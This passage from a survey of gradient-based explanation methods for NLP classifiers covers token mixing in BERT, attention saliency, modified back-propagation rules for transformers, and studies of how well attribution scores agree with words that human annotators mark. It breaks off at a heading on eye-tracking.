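Brunner and colleagues ran 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, through BERT. A token's median share of the contribution to its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Even the last figure is well above an equal share, which would be under 2% for a text of average length, and a token usually remained the largest single contributor to its own position. But by the last two layers, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the outside influence came from close neighbours, although distant words contributed more in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

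Using a linear transformation, they could also match 93% of the vectors in the last layer to the right token in the text. So a researcher can usually say which word a high-scoring position belongs to. But that word may not be why the position scored highly, since nearly nine tenths of the sensitivity at a typical position in the last layer is to other tokens.

### Tracing a position back to the words

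The Jacobian also provides a way back from a position to the words. To find how much word i affected the class score through position j, one multiplies the gradient at that position by the Jacobian and takes the dot product with the word's embedding:

score of word i through position j = ((∂h_j/∂x_i)ᵀ g_j) · x_i

In the example, the position of "good" in the middle layer passes −2 to the word "not" and −1 to the word "good". Summing the results for each word over all positions gives ordinary gradient times input at the embeddings, which loses the information about the middle layer. The calculation is informative when it starts from a few chosen positions, such as the highest-scoring ones.

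Tracing one position takes one extra backward pass. Brunner and colleagues' shares take far more computation because they require the complete Jacobian, which takes a separate backward pass for each number in the vector (768 in BERT). *GlobEnc* (2022) used a related measure, which multiplies the Jacobian between neighbouring layers by the layer's input. This measure took about two hours to process 256 sentences, while all the other methods in the same analysis took five seconds combined.

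The shares are also computed without the class score. They measure how strongly a vector responds to a word in any direction, including directions that don't affect the classification. A word can therefore have a large share in an important position and still have no influence on the decision. This matters less in *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2020), which trained a network to represent a text with several distinct vectors and used the same kind of derivative to examine what each vector had learned. The heatmaps suggest that one vector responded mostly to positive words and another to negative ones, but the paper doesn't test this further.

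### Scoring BERT's layers

Researchers often study what a language model represents by probing. They freeze the model, take its vectors from one layer, and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict a property of the sentence, such as its tense. If the probe succeeds, that layer must contain the information, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show where in the sentence it is. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, used gradients to locate it.

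Their probe receives the average of the vectors at a layer, so the gradient is the same for every position, and they multiply it by each position's own vector:

score of position i at layer l = (∂y/∂h_avg^l) · h_i^l

where y is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. The gradient passes through the probe and stops there, without continuing back through BERT. The scores therefore show which positions the probe drew on and leave open which words put the information there.

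In one task, half of the sentences had two neighbouring words swapped. The swapped words got much higher scores than the same words in the correct order, as one would hope. Another task asked whether the two clauses of a sentence were in their original order. For example, "The glass broke and i cut myself" was changed to "i cut myself and the glass broke". Some of the highest scores went to "and" and "but", even though the conjunction is the same in both versions and a person asked to explain what was wrong would be unlikely to point to it. The mixing explains this result. When Mohebbi and colleagues reversed the clauses, BERT's vector for "and" or "but" changed considerably while the vectors for the other words hardly changed, so the network had stored a fact about the whole sentence at the position of the conjunction.

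Punctuation had a similar role when the probe estimated sentence length. Its accuracy fell from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last, and in the higher layers the full stop and BERT's end-of-sentence marker scored highest. For tense, verb endings such as "ed" scored highest, as a linguist might expect.

Since the scores depend on a trained probe, they could reflect the probe more than BERT. To check this, Mohebbi and colleagues trained new probes on a tenth of the data. The average correlation between old and new scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 across the five tasks. That is reassuring, but the lower correlations still allow considerable disagreement about individual words. The separate measurements of how much the vectors changed are stronger evidence because they don't involve a probe.

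### Attention saliency

One can also take the gradient with respect to an attention weight, or with respect to the raw attention score that the network converts into a weight. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, did this for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their model, ESIM, reads each sentence separately and then computes an attention score e_ij for each pair of words, one from each sentence, based on how similar their vectors are. The saliency of a pair is the size of the gradient of the decision's score S:

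saliency of pair (i, j) = |∂S/∂e_ij|

They paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three second sentences, in which the kid is taking a nap, having fun "with her family", and simply having fun. The model correctly classified these pairs as contradiction, neither, and implication, respectively. Its attention looked much the same each time because it mainly matched similar words, but the saliency maps differed. For the contradiction, the strongest pairs linked "is playing" to "taking a nap". For the sentence that was neither implied nor contradicted, the strongest pair was "kid" and "her family", the detail missing from the first sentence.

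Saliency also differed between two versions of the model whose attention maps were similar. Given "John ordered a book from amazon" or "Mary ordered a book from amazon", the models had to judge "A man ordered a book". The larger model answered correctly both times, while the smaller one answered "neither" both times. The larger model's saliency was concentrated on the pairs linking "John" and "Mary" to "man", and the smaller model's on "ordered". ESIM computes its attention scores before it compares the sentences, so attention can only show which words the model aligned.

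Ghaeini and colleagues base their case on a few worked examples. The highlighted pairs make sense to a reader, which is evidence of plausibility, but the researchers did not remove any of the pairs to see whether the decision changed.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran that kind of test on a large scale. They trained classifiers on three sets of reviews and a set of questions sorted by topic. Each classifier had a final attention layer that combined vectors for words or sentences into a single vector for the text. They ranked the attention weights in four ways: by size, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. For each test text, they set the weights to zero one at a time in ranked order, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision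 changed. A good ranking should put the important items first and so need few removals.

Ranking by attention did better than chance but often clearly worse than ranking by the gradient. In ten of the 16 classifiers that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking to change the decision for more than half of the test texts. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often worked slightly better than the gradient alone. Removing only the item with the most attention usually left the decision unchanged. In the standard version of the model, which typically attends to ten or fewer sentences, this happened for at least 84% of texts in every dataset.

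The test favours the gradient to some extent, because Serrano and Smith measured importance by changing attention weights, and the gradient with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing it. Their result also concerns vectors that already contain information from other words. They acknowledge that they are testing a low standard, whether attention describes the importance of its own layer's inputs, and attention often failed to meet even that.

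Brunner and colleagues found that different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output, which is a reason for caution in interpreting them. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel, and each head outputs a weighted sum of one vector per position. In BERT these vectors span at most 64 dimensions. Once a text is a little longer than 64 tokens, some of the vectors must be combinations of others, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. A large weight may therefore be partly arbitrary. Moving from one equivalent set to another doesn't change the class score, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

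### Repairing the backward pass

Gradients fail in particular ways inside transformers, and some researchers address these failures by changing back-propagation. The approach goes back to layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that distributes the output score backwards through the network, aiming to keep the total credit the same at every layer. Recent versions leave the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, they follow rules that treat certain input-dependent quantities as constants, then compute gradient times input with the altered gradients. Each rule corrects for a failure in a particular part of the transformer. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for several versions, including RelP (2025) and AttnLRP (2024).

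Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Doubling it to (6, 2) gives the same result. Because scaling the vector doesn't change the output, gradient times input across this step adds up to zero, however much the output matters. The rule avoids this by treating the standard deviation as a constant. In the example, the first output is then half the difference between the two inputs, which get credits of 1.5 and −0.5, adding up to the actual output of 1.

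Many transformers use the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1. At x = −0.75, GELU's output is about −0.17, but its slope is almost zero, so x gets almost no credit from an ordinary gradient. RelP and AttnLRP hold the factor constant, so x gets credit for the whole −0.17.

When a network multiplies two quantities a and b that both depend on the input, gradient times input assigns ab to each, for a total of 2ab. Halving both attributions corrects the double counting.

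An attention layer multiplies attention weights by vectors, and the weights also depend on the words. RelP holds the weights constant, so credit flows only through the vectors. This avoids double counting, but a word gets no credit for directing attention to other words. AttnLRP also passes credit through the weights, applying the halving rule to the products along that path.

**Saturated attention.** If two positions have raw attention scores of 6 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.998. A small change to either score then barely changes the weights, so the gradient nearly vanishes, as it does for a confident classifier's probability. The GIM method (2026) halves the raw scores when it computes this part of the backward pass, which makes the gradient about nine times as large in this case.

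The results are no longer gradients of anything the network computes, so they don't measure how the network responds to small changes. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are more faithful.

### Attention heads, layers and learned features

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 scores parts of the network instead of words. These parts may be attention heads, MLP layers (which process each position separately, between the attention layers), single neurons, or learned features (patterns of activity that a second network has learned to pick out). Arora and colleagues compared scoring methods on an existing benchmark with twelve combinations of task and language model. In every task, the model predicts the next token, such as the answer to a sum.

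Each test uses a pair of prompts with different right answers. The gradient score of a component is the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient:

score = (h_first − h_second) · ∂ℓ/∂h

where ℓ is the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of the second's. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, and it needs one backward pass for all the components together. The direct alternative is to swap in each component's output from the second prompt and run the model again. In this comparison, that took between 63,000 and 144,000 runs for each task.

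To test a ranking, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked components unchanged and replaces all the others with their values from the second prompt. It repeats this with 0.1% to 100% of the components kept, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. The main score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues also report compactness, which measures whether the model still prefers the right answer and gives much more weight to small sets of components. The table shows averages for attention heads and MLP layers.

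| Method | CPR | Compactness | Backward passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 | 10 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 1 |

Gradient times input did badly. On one task, it scored 0.25 with three of the four models, no better than a random ranking. AttnLRP's average score was nearly three times as high with the same number of backward passes, so repairing the backward pass helped here. RelP, which differs from AttnLRP mainly in how it treats attention, did much worse than AttnLRP. Letting ordinary gradients flow through the attention weights raised RelP's score only to 0.85, which suggests that the halving rule matters too.

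Matryoshka attribution, the new method, learns its scores over 500 training steps. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the components that best preserve the answer move up the ranking. Arora and colleagues prove that the first adjustment is a version of gradient times input and, on average over the random choices, a version of integrated gradients. The method differs from these two in its later steps. Its lead in the table needs some qualification because it trains on the same logit difference that CPR measures and because, as Arora and colleagues point out, CPR depends mostly on large sets of components. On compactness, integrated gradients with ten points came within 0.01 of Matryoshka attribution. When Arora and colleagues scored finer parts, including neurons and learned features, Matryoshka attribution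 again had the highest CPR, but integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on compactness.

These rankings describe how a model handles a whole task, not why it gave one text a particular label. They are also hard to compare with human judgement, because people can mark a word such as "not" as a reason for a label but can't judge the importance of an attention head. Even when the scores belong to positions or pairs of words, researchers have done little to compare them with human judgement. Mohebbi and colleagues checked their scores against swaps they had made themselves, Ghaeini and colleagues relied on examples that look sensible, and Serrano and Smith tested only the effect on the model. To compare such scores with human rationales, researchers must first trace them back to the input words, as some have done with relevance propagation in prompted language models.

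## Agreement with the words people mark

Scores at the embeddings are the easiest to compare with human judgement because each one belongs to a word that a person could also have marked. Several research teams have made the comparison, and gradients agreed with people better than rival methods in some experiments and worse in others. The outcome depends on how each team reduced the gradient to one number, which rival methods it tested, and what it asked people to mark.

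### How people mark words

An annotator usually sees a text together with its correct label and marks the words that support that label. The rules for marking vary between datasets. In e-SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, as in "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". If the first sentence implied the second, they had to mark at least one word in the first. If the first neither implied nor contradicted the second, they could mark words in the second sentence only.

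The annotators of a widely used set of film reviews were not told to mark all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two fluent English speakers to mark everything relevant in the 200 test reviews. In a sample of validation reviews, exhaustive marks covered 19% of the text, while the original marks for the validation set covered about 7%. Sparse marks understate how well every method performs, because a method loses points when it highlights a relevant word that the annotators left unmarked.

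In other datasets, annotators marked whole sentences. The marked text includes many words that nobody would call a reason on their own, so a method that picks out single words can't match the marks closely.

### How agreement is scored

Take the seven-word review again, *A slow but wonderful film from Spielberg.* Suppose a person marks "wonderful" and "film", and a method ranks "wonderful" first, "Spielberg" second and "film" third. To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking and stops at each marked word to work out what share of the words so far are marked. At "wonderful" the share is 1 out of 1, and at "film" it is 2 out of 3:

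average precision = (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83

A perfect ranking scores 1. Mean average precision is the average over all the texts in a dataset.

The score of a random ranking depends on how much of the text people marked. In the datasets that Atanasova and colleagues used, people marked about 7% of the tokens in a film review and about half of those in a tweet. Random rankings scored 0.08 on the reviews and 0.57 on the tweets, so a score of 0.6 would be far above chance for a review but barely above it for a tweet.

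Precision is the share of highlighted words that people marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the method highlighted. Highlighting more words raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers every possible cut-off for highlighting. Average precision summarises the same curve, so the two measures usually give similar results, though they can differ a lot when many words have the same score.

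Token F1 requires choosing a cut-off. It combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If the method highlights its top two words, "wonderful" and "Spielberg", precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. With the top three, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a difference in F1 between two papers may reflect only the number of words highlighted. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reduces this problem by averaging over 19 cut-offs.

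Some papers report intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of words that both the person and the method chose, divided by the number that either chose. With the top two words, it is 1/3. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) converts IoU into an F1 score with the formula 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which equals the token F1 for any single text. DeYoung and colleagues also report an "IOU F1", but they count a highlighted span as correct if its IoU with a marked span is above 0.5, so the two scores are not comparable even though they share a name.

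Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

When the method highlights its top two words, it and the person agree on five of the seven words, or 71%. If each had picked two words at random, they would have agreed on an average of 59%. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.30. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

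### How far people agree with one another

People don't agree perfectly either, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target. DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.74 for e-SNLI. Kappa for their other datasets ranges from 0.62 to 0.85.

These figures somewhat overstate how well annotators agree, because for film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator's own vote. Each film review had two annotators, so a majority meant that both had marked the word. On average, one annotator marked only 69% of the words that the other had marked. Comparing the two directly would give a kappa below 0.71.

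Agreement also varies with the subject. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, for three datasets. Alpha is 0.84 for short sentences from film reviews, 0.64 for judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which annotators marked hateful or offensive words. The last figure indicates considerable disagreement about which words matter. For the first two datasets, two people checked words that a language model had proposed, and starting from the same suggestions probably raised their agreement.

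### Six techniques on three datasets

Atanasova and colleagues compared six techniques on e-SNLI, full-length film reviews, and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. On each dataset they trained a CNN (a network that detects patterns in short runs of words), an LSTM and BERT. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

Three of the techniques use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which lets only non-negative gradients pass back through each ReLU. Each of these three has an L2 version and a mean version. The other three techniques are occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME.

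The study concludes that gradient methods perform best based on an average over five properties, only one of which is agreement with people. Its appendix reports agreement separately. The table shows the mean average precision, with e-SNLI labelled "pairs".

| Technique | BERT, pairs | BERT, films | BERT, tweets | CNN, pairs | CNN, films | CNN, tweets | LSTM, pairs | LSTM, films | LSTM, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
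| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.119 | 0.789 | 0.396 | 0.086 | 0.605 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.429 | 0.089 | 0.638 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 | 0.487 | 0.090 | 0.760 | 0.358 | 0.086 | 0.694 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 | 0.600 | 0.115 | 0.815 | 0.502 | 0.108 | 0.710 |
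| Gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.114 | 0.816 | 0.502 | 0.108 | 0.710 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.113 | 0.774 | 0.511 | 0.110 | 0.697 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 | 0.435 | 0.121 | 0.736 | 0.364 | 0.098 | 0.570 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 | 0.600 | 0.114 | 0.815 | 0.502 | 0.109 | 0.711 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.589 | 0.269 | 0.076 | 0.501 | 0.333 | 0.102 | 0.527 |

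A gradient method scored highest in eight of the nine columns. The exception is the CNN on film reviews, where LIME scored highest and Shapley sampling also beat all three L2 versions, though by small margins. With BERT, the L2 version of gradient times input scored highest on every dataset. Its lead was large on e-SNLI and small on tweets, where LIME beat the plain gradient.

How the gradient was reduced to one score per word mattered more than which gradient technique was used. With BERT on e-SNLI, gradient times input scored 0.624 with the L2 norm and 0.356 with the mean. The mean versions of gradient times input and guided backpropagation fell below random scores in five of their 18 results. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. The mean also keeps the sign, so a word with a large negative score drops to the bottom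 of the ranking even if the classifier is very sensitive to it.

The plain gradient is an exception, since its mean and L2 versions scored almost the same. One would expect this if the software took absolute values before averaging, which amounts to using the L1 norm.

The name "gradient times input" covers two different methods here. The mean version divides the usual dot product by the number of entries, so it ranks words in the same order as the dot product. The L2 version takes the length of the vector of entry-by-entry products, which discards the sign. The L2 version scored highest with BERT, while the usual method scored below LIME in eight of the nine columns.

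Atanasova and colleagues also computed agreement scores for untrained networks with random weights. For BERT on e-SNLI, the L2 version of gradient times input scored 0.624 with training and 0.254 without, so the agreement depended on what BERT had learned. For the LSTM on film reviews, a poor classifier with an F1 of 0.57, it scored 0.110 with training and 0.107 without. The LSTM's gradients agreed with people slightly better than LIME did, but almost all of that agreement was present before training.

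Word importance scores from a more accurate network do not necessarily agree better with the words people mark. On e-SNLI, the LSTM classified slightly better than the CNN (F1 of 0.79 against 0.77), but its best agreement score was 0.51 against the CNN's 0.60.

The comparison included neither attention weights nor integrated gradients, so it cannot support the claim that gradients match human judgement better than attention does. Other experiments suggest that attention matches it better.

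### When attention or LIME agrees better

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME on all seven ERASER datasets. For five, the classifier passed BERT's output through an LSTM and then an attention layer. The documents in Evidence Inference (reports of medical trials) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages) were too long for BERT, so their classifiers used fixed word embeddings instead. The table gives the AUPRC.

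| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
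| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

The gradient did not score highest on any of the seven datasets. Attention beat it on Evidence Inference, BoolQ, film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E. LIME beat it on FEVER and e-SNLI, and by a negligible 0.001 on BoolQ. The gradient did slightly worse than random scores on BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E.

Attention's two largest wins are doubtful. If a method gave every token in an Evidence Inference document the same score, its precision-recall curve would have only two points, with a precision of 1 at zero recall (by convention) and about 0.014 at full recall. The area under a straight line between them is 0.507, and attention scored 0.506. The same calculation for BoolQ gives about 0.54, close to attention's 0.525. The attention weights may have been nearly uniform on these long documents, in which case the high scores are an artefact of the measure.

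The differences between methods are more believable on film reviews and MultiRC, where attention led by a modest margin and every method beat random scores. On CoS-E no method did much better than chance, and on FEVER only LIME did.

The e-SNLI result contradicts the one from Atanasova and colleagues. With BERT, they found that the gradient's L2 norm beat LIME by 0.62 to 0.47, whereas LIME beat the gradient by 0.51 to 0.42 in ERASER. Both teams used human marks from the same dataset, but their classifiers had different final layers, and they may also have reduced the gradient to one score in different ways. Whatever the cause, a method's rank on one classifier doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

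Attention also did better when the human evidence was a correction instead of a highlight. In *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, Stevens and Su (2020) trained models to decide whether a sentence needed editing, using sentences from scientific papers that professional editors had corrected. They treated the words an editor had deleted as the human rationale. Annotators who highlight an already labelled text may not choose the words that led the first person to the label, whereas deleted words are the ones the editor acted on. Stevens and Su kept 1,321 corrected misspellings and 6,741 deletions with nothing inserted, two kinds of edit for which the deleted words were reason enough to edit the sentence.

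Stevens and Su scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. For BERT on misspellings, attention scored 0.84 and gradient times input scored 0.41, or 0.70 when they took its absolute value. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but trained on more text, the scores on the harder deletions were 0.60 for attention, 0.17 for gradient times input and 0.32 for its absolute value. These results support attention over signed gradient times input, which also did badly for Atanasova and colleagues. They don't show how attention compares with a gradient norm, because Stevens and Su did not test one.

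Chiang and Lee did test gradient norms on 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 CoS-E questions. They chose texts with clear answers, collected marks under seven different sets of instructions, and highlighted as many words as people had marked on average. For each text they used the highest of the method's three kappas with individual annotators, which raises all the scores. The table gives the range across the seven sets of instructions.

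| Method | Film reviews | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.39 to 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.40 to 0.43 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 to 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| Occlusion | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| LIME | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.25 |

The gradient norm agreed more closely with the words people marked than occlusion and LIME did, under every instruction on both datasets. Integrated gradients, which Chiang and Lee also reduced to a norm, agreed more closely than the gradient norm under only two instructions, both on film reviews. The plain and smoothed gradients agreed with people more closely on CoS-E than on film reviews, even though the classifier answered only 48.5% of the CoS-E questions correctly, so close agreement evidently did not require a good classifier.

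The gap between LIME and gradients almost disappears in *aspect-based* sentiment analysis, where the classifier must judge the opinion expressed about one aspect of a product or service. For "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired", the answer is positive for the location and negative for the service. In *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Wagner and Foster (2023) trained BERT on laptop and restaurant reviews with 12 random seeds. They compared LIME and the L2 version of gradient times input with the sentiment expressions that annotators had marked. With a fixed share of each sentence highlighted, both methods only just exceeded the token F1 of 0.61 that highlighting every word would have given, and not in every run.

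The length of the highlights explains much of this. When Wagner and Foster chose the best possible length for each sentence, F1 rose to 0.81 for the gradient and 0.84 for LIME. Both methods also contributed to the disagreement by often highlighting words such as "food" and "service", which the annotators had left out because they express no sentiment. The classifier probably needs these words to find the opinion in question. People also tend to mark phrases. Of the human rationales, 82% were a single unbroken stretch, compared with only 8% of the gradient's at the length that gave the best agreement.

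*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares attention, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME with human marks in several languages, and also finds that no method consistently agrees best with people. Agreement varied with the dataset and with the rule for turning scores into highlights. Attention and the two gradient methods ranked tokens more like one another than like LIME. They often picked out pieces of words inside compound slurs, whereas LIME scored whole words and often missed parts of such slurs.

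### Larger models and written explanations

The experiments above all compare methods, but Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) used a single method, integrated gradients, to compare models in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*. They trained eight models for natural language inference: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, an LSTM model, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

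The human evidence came from people who tried to write sentences that would fool a model. When they succeeded, they explained in their own words why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had gone wrong. Prasad and colleagues turned these explanations into word scores in three ways. The simplest was to check whether each word of the input, apart from common words such as "the", appeared in the explanation. They also trained models on the explanations and applied integrated gradients to those models. Finally, three of the researchers read 60 of the explanations and marked the words they thought each writer had in mind.

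They then correlated the human scores with the absolute values of the model's integrated gradients. They subtracted the correlation they got when they paired the text with an explanation of a different text, because some words might score highly in every text. The table gives the results for word overlap and for the researchers' marks, along with the models' accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Word overlap | Researchers' marks |
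|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.1% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| LSTM-based | 40.0% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On all three measures, BERT-base's importance scores agreed best with the words people marked, and each base model's scores agreed better than those of its larger version. The LSTM-based and bag-of-words models did worse than BERT-base, even though they are smaller.

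Models' accuracy was not consistently linked to their agreement with the marked words. Agreement with the researchers' marks had a correlation of 0.42 with accuracy, but this was entirely due to the bag-of-words model, which scored poorly on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04. The word-overlap measure did correlate with accuracy (0.39) over the full set of errors, so a link can't be ruled out. Accuracy on HANS, a test designed to catch models that use crude shortcuts, was unrelated to agreement on any of the measures.

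The study covers only texts that the models got wrong, because people wrote explanations only when they succeeded in fooling a model. Each explanation mixes reasons for the right answer with guesses about the error. Word overlap is a rough substitute for marked words, with a correlation of only 0.24 with the researchers' marks. The experiment also can't show whether the larger models relied on unexpected words or whether integrated gradients described those models less accurately.

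### Whether human marks are a good standard

If people mark the words that justify a label, a classifier should be able to reach the same answer from those words alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four types of model: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa. They measured how far the probability of a classifier's original answer fell when the classifier was given only the marked words. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets the marked words preserved its answers less well than they preserved those of logistic regression or random forests.

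Sometimes the marks were incomplete. For the claim that *No Way Out* was released in 1997, the annotator had marked "It was released on July 1, 1997" but not the previous sentence, which names the album. RoBERTa's confidence in its answer fell sharply when it saw only the marked words. In other cases the model was at fault. A person can see that "sits" and "laying" contradict each other, but those two words were not enough for RoBERTa.

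On MultiRC, RoBERTa gave more correct answers from the marked sentences than from the full text, even though the probability it assigned to its original answers fell. People evidently marked the reasons for the correct label, which are not always the reasons behind the classifier's answer.

The same happened in Wagner and Foster's experiment. A BERT classifier trained and tested only on the sentiment expressions was 90.1% accurate, compared with 84.6% for one given whole sentences. The words people marked were useful, and the whole-sentence classifier was not making full use of them. If so, a faithful explanation of that classifier should differ from the human marks, as in the Spielberg example.

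Part of the gain may come from the marks, because annotators knew the label when they made them. A neutral sentence with no opinion has no sentiment expression to mark, so the classifier can learn to label a blank input neutral. e-SNLI has a similar leak, since annotators marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence implied the other but only 16% when the pair was neutral.

Carton and colleagues also removed marked words at random to see how quickly the rest became insufficient. Sufficiency declined slowly in film reviews, and they conclude that many of the marks were redundant. A reviewer may praise a film ten times, and a classifier may need only three of those phrases. A method that describes the classifier faithfully could then give the other seven low scores, which would lower its recall.

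*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that how well human-marked words preserved a model's predictions did not predict whether using the marks in training would improve a classifier, or whether a model could easily learn to identify the marked words.

The human standard also depends on the instructions annotators receive. Chiang and Lee asked one group to mark words that support the label, a second to mark words critical for predicting it, and a third to mark only words whose removal would make them less confident. Two more groups saw examples, one with short stretches marked and the other with long ones. On film reviews, the share of words marked ranged from 21% under the removal instruction to 45% with the long examples. Annotators agreed most under the removal instruction, and showing examples did not improve agreement.

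This affected the ranking of methods. With the removal instruction on film reviews, integrated gradients reached a kappa of 0.47 and the plain gradient 0.42. With the long examples, integrated gradients scored 0.34, below the plain gradient at 0.41. Occlusion reached 0.34 with the removal instruction, which matched one of its best results but was well behind the gradient methods. It might have been expected to benefit most from that instruction, since it scores a word by masking it.

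Before running these comparisons, Chiang and Lee recruited workers with different approval ratings on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Among workers who only needed a rating above 80%, about 17% of the submissions for CoS-E marked no words, although the instructions said that blank answers would be rejected. Requiring a rating above 95% cut this to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first words of a text or chose words apparently at random. Chiang and Lee eventually selected reliable workers by hand. They also point out that the published accounts don't specify both the annotators' qualifications and their detailed instructions for any of the seven ERASER datasets.

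Even careful annotators disagree, so researchers must decide how to merge their marks. Suppose all three annotators mark "wonderful" in the Spielberg review and only one marks "film". Under a majority rule, "wonderful" is the only correct word, and the earlier ranking scores a perfect average precision of 1. Under the union rule, which *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* uses, both words count and the same ranking scores 0.83. *Disagreeing Rationales* instead gives each word a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how many annotators marked it.

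Merging can also hide differences between groups of annotators. If only some of them recognise a coded insult, a majority vote may drop it from the merged marks, and a method that highlights it will score lower. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) examines the related problem of whether agreement with human marks in HateXplain differs by the group a post targets, rather than by the group an annotator belongs to. To learn whether annotators from the targeted groups would mark different words, researchers would need to record who made each mark.

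## Agreement with eye movements during reading

Annotators usually mark words after they know the label, and their choices change with the instructions. Eye tracking avoids both problems because it records what people do as they read. Eye-tracking experiments are one source of the claim that gradients match people better than attention weights do, and in some of them the gap is very large. But its size depends on which attention weights researchers use. Much of the agreement between gradients and eye movements arises because readers spend longer on long and rare words, which also tend to have higher gradient scores.

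### What fixation duration measures

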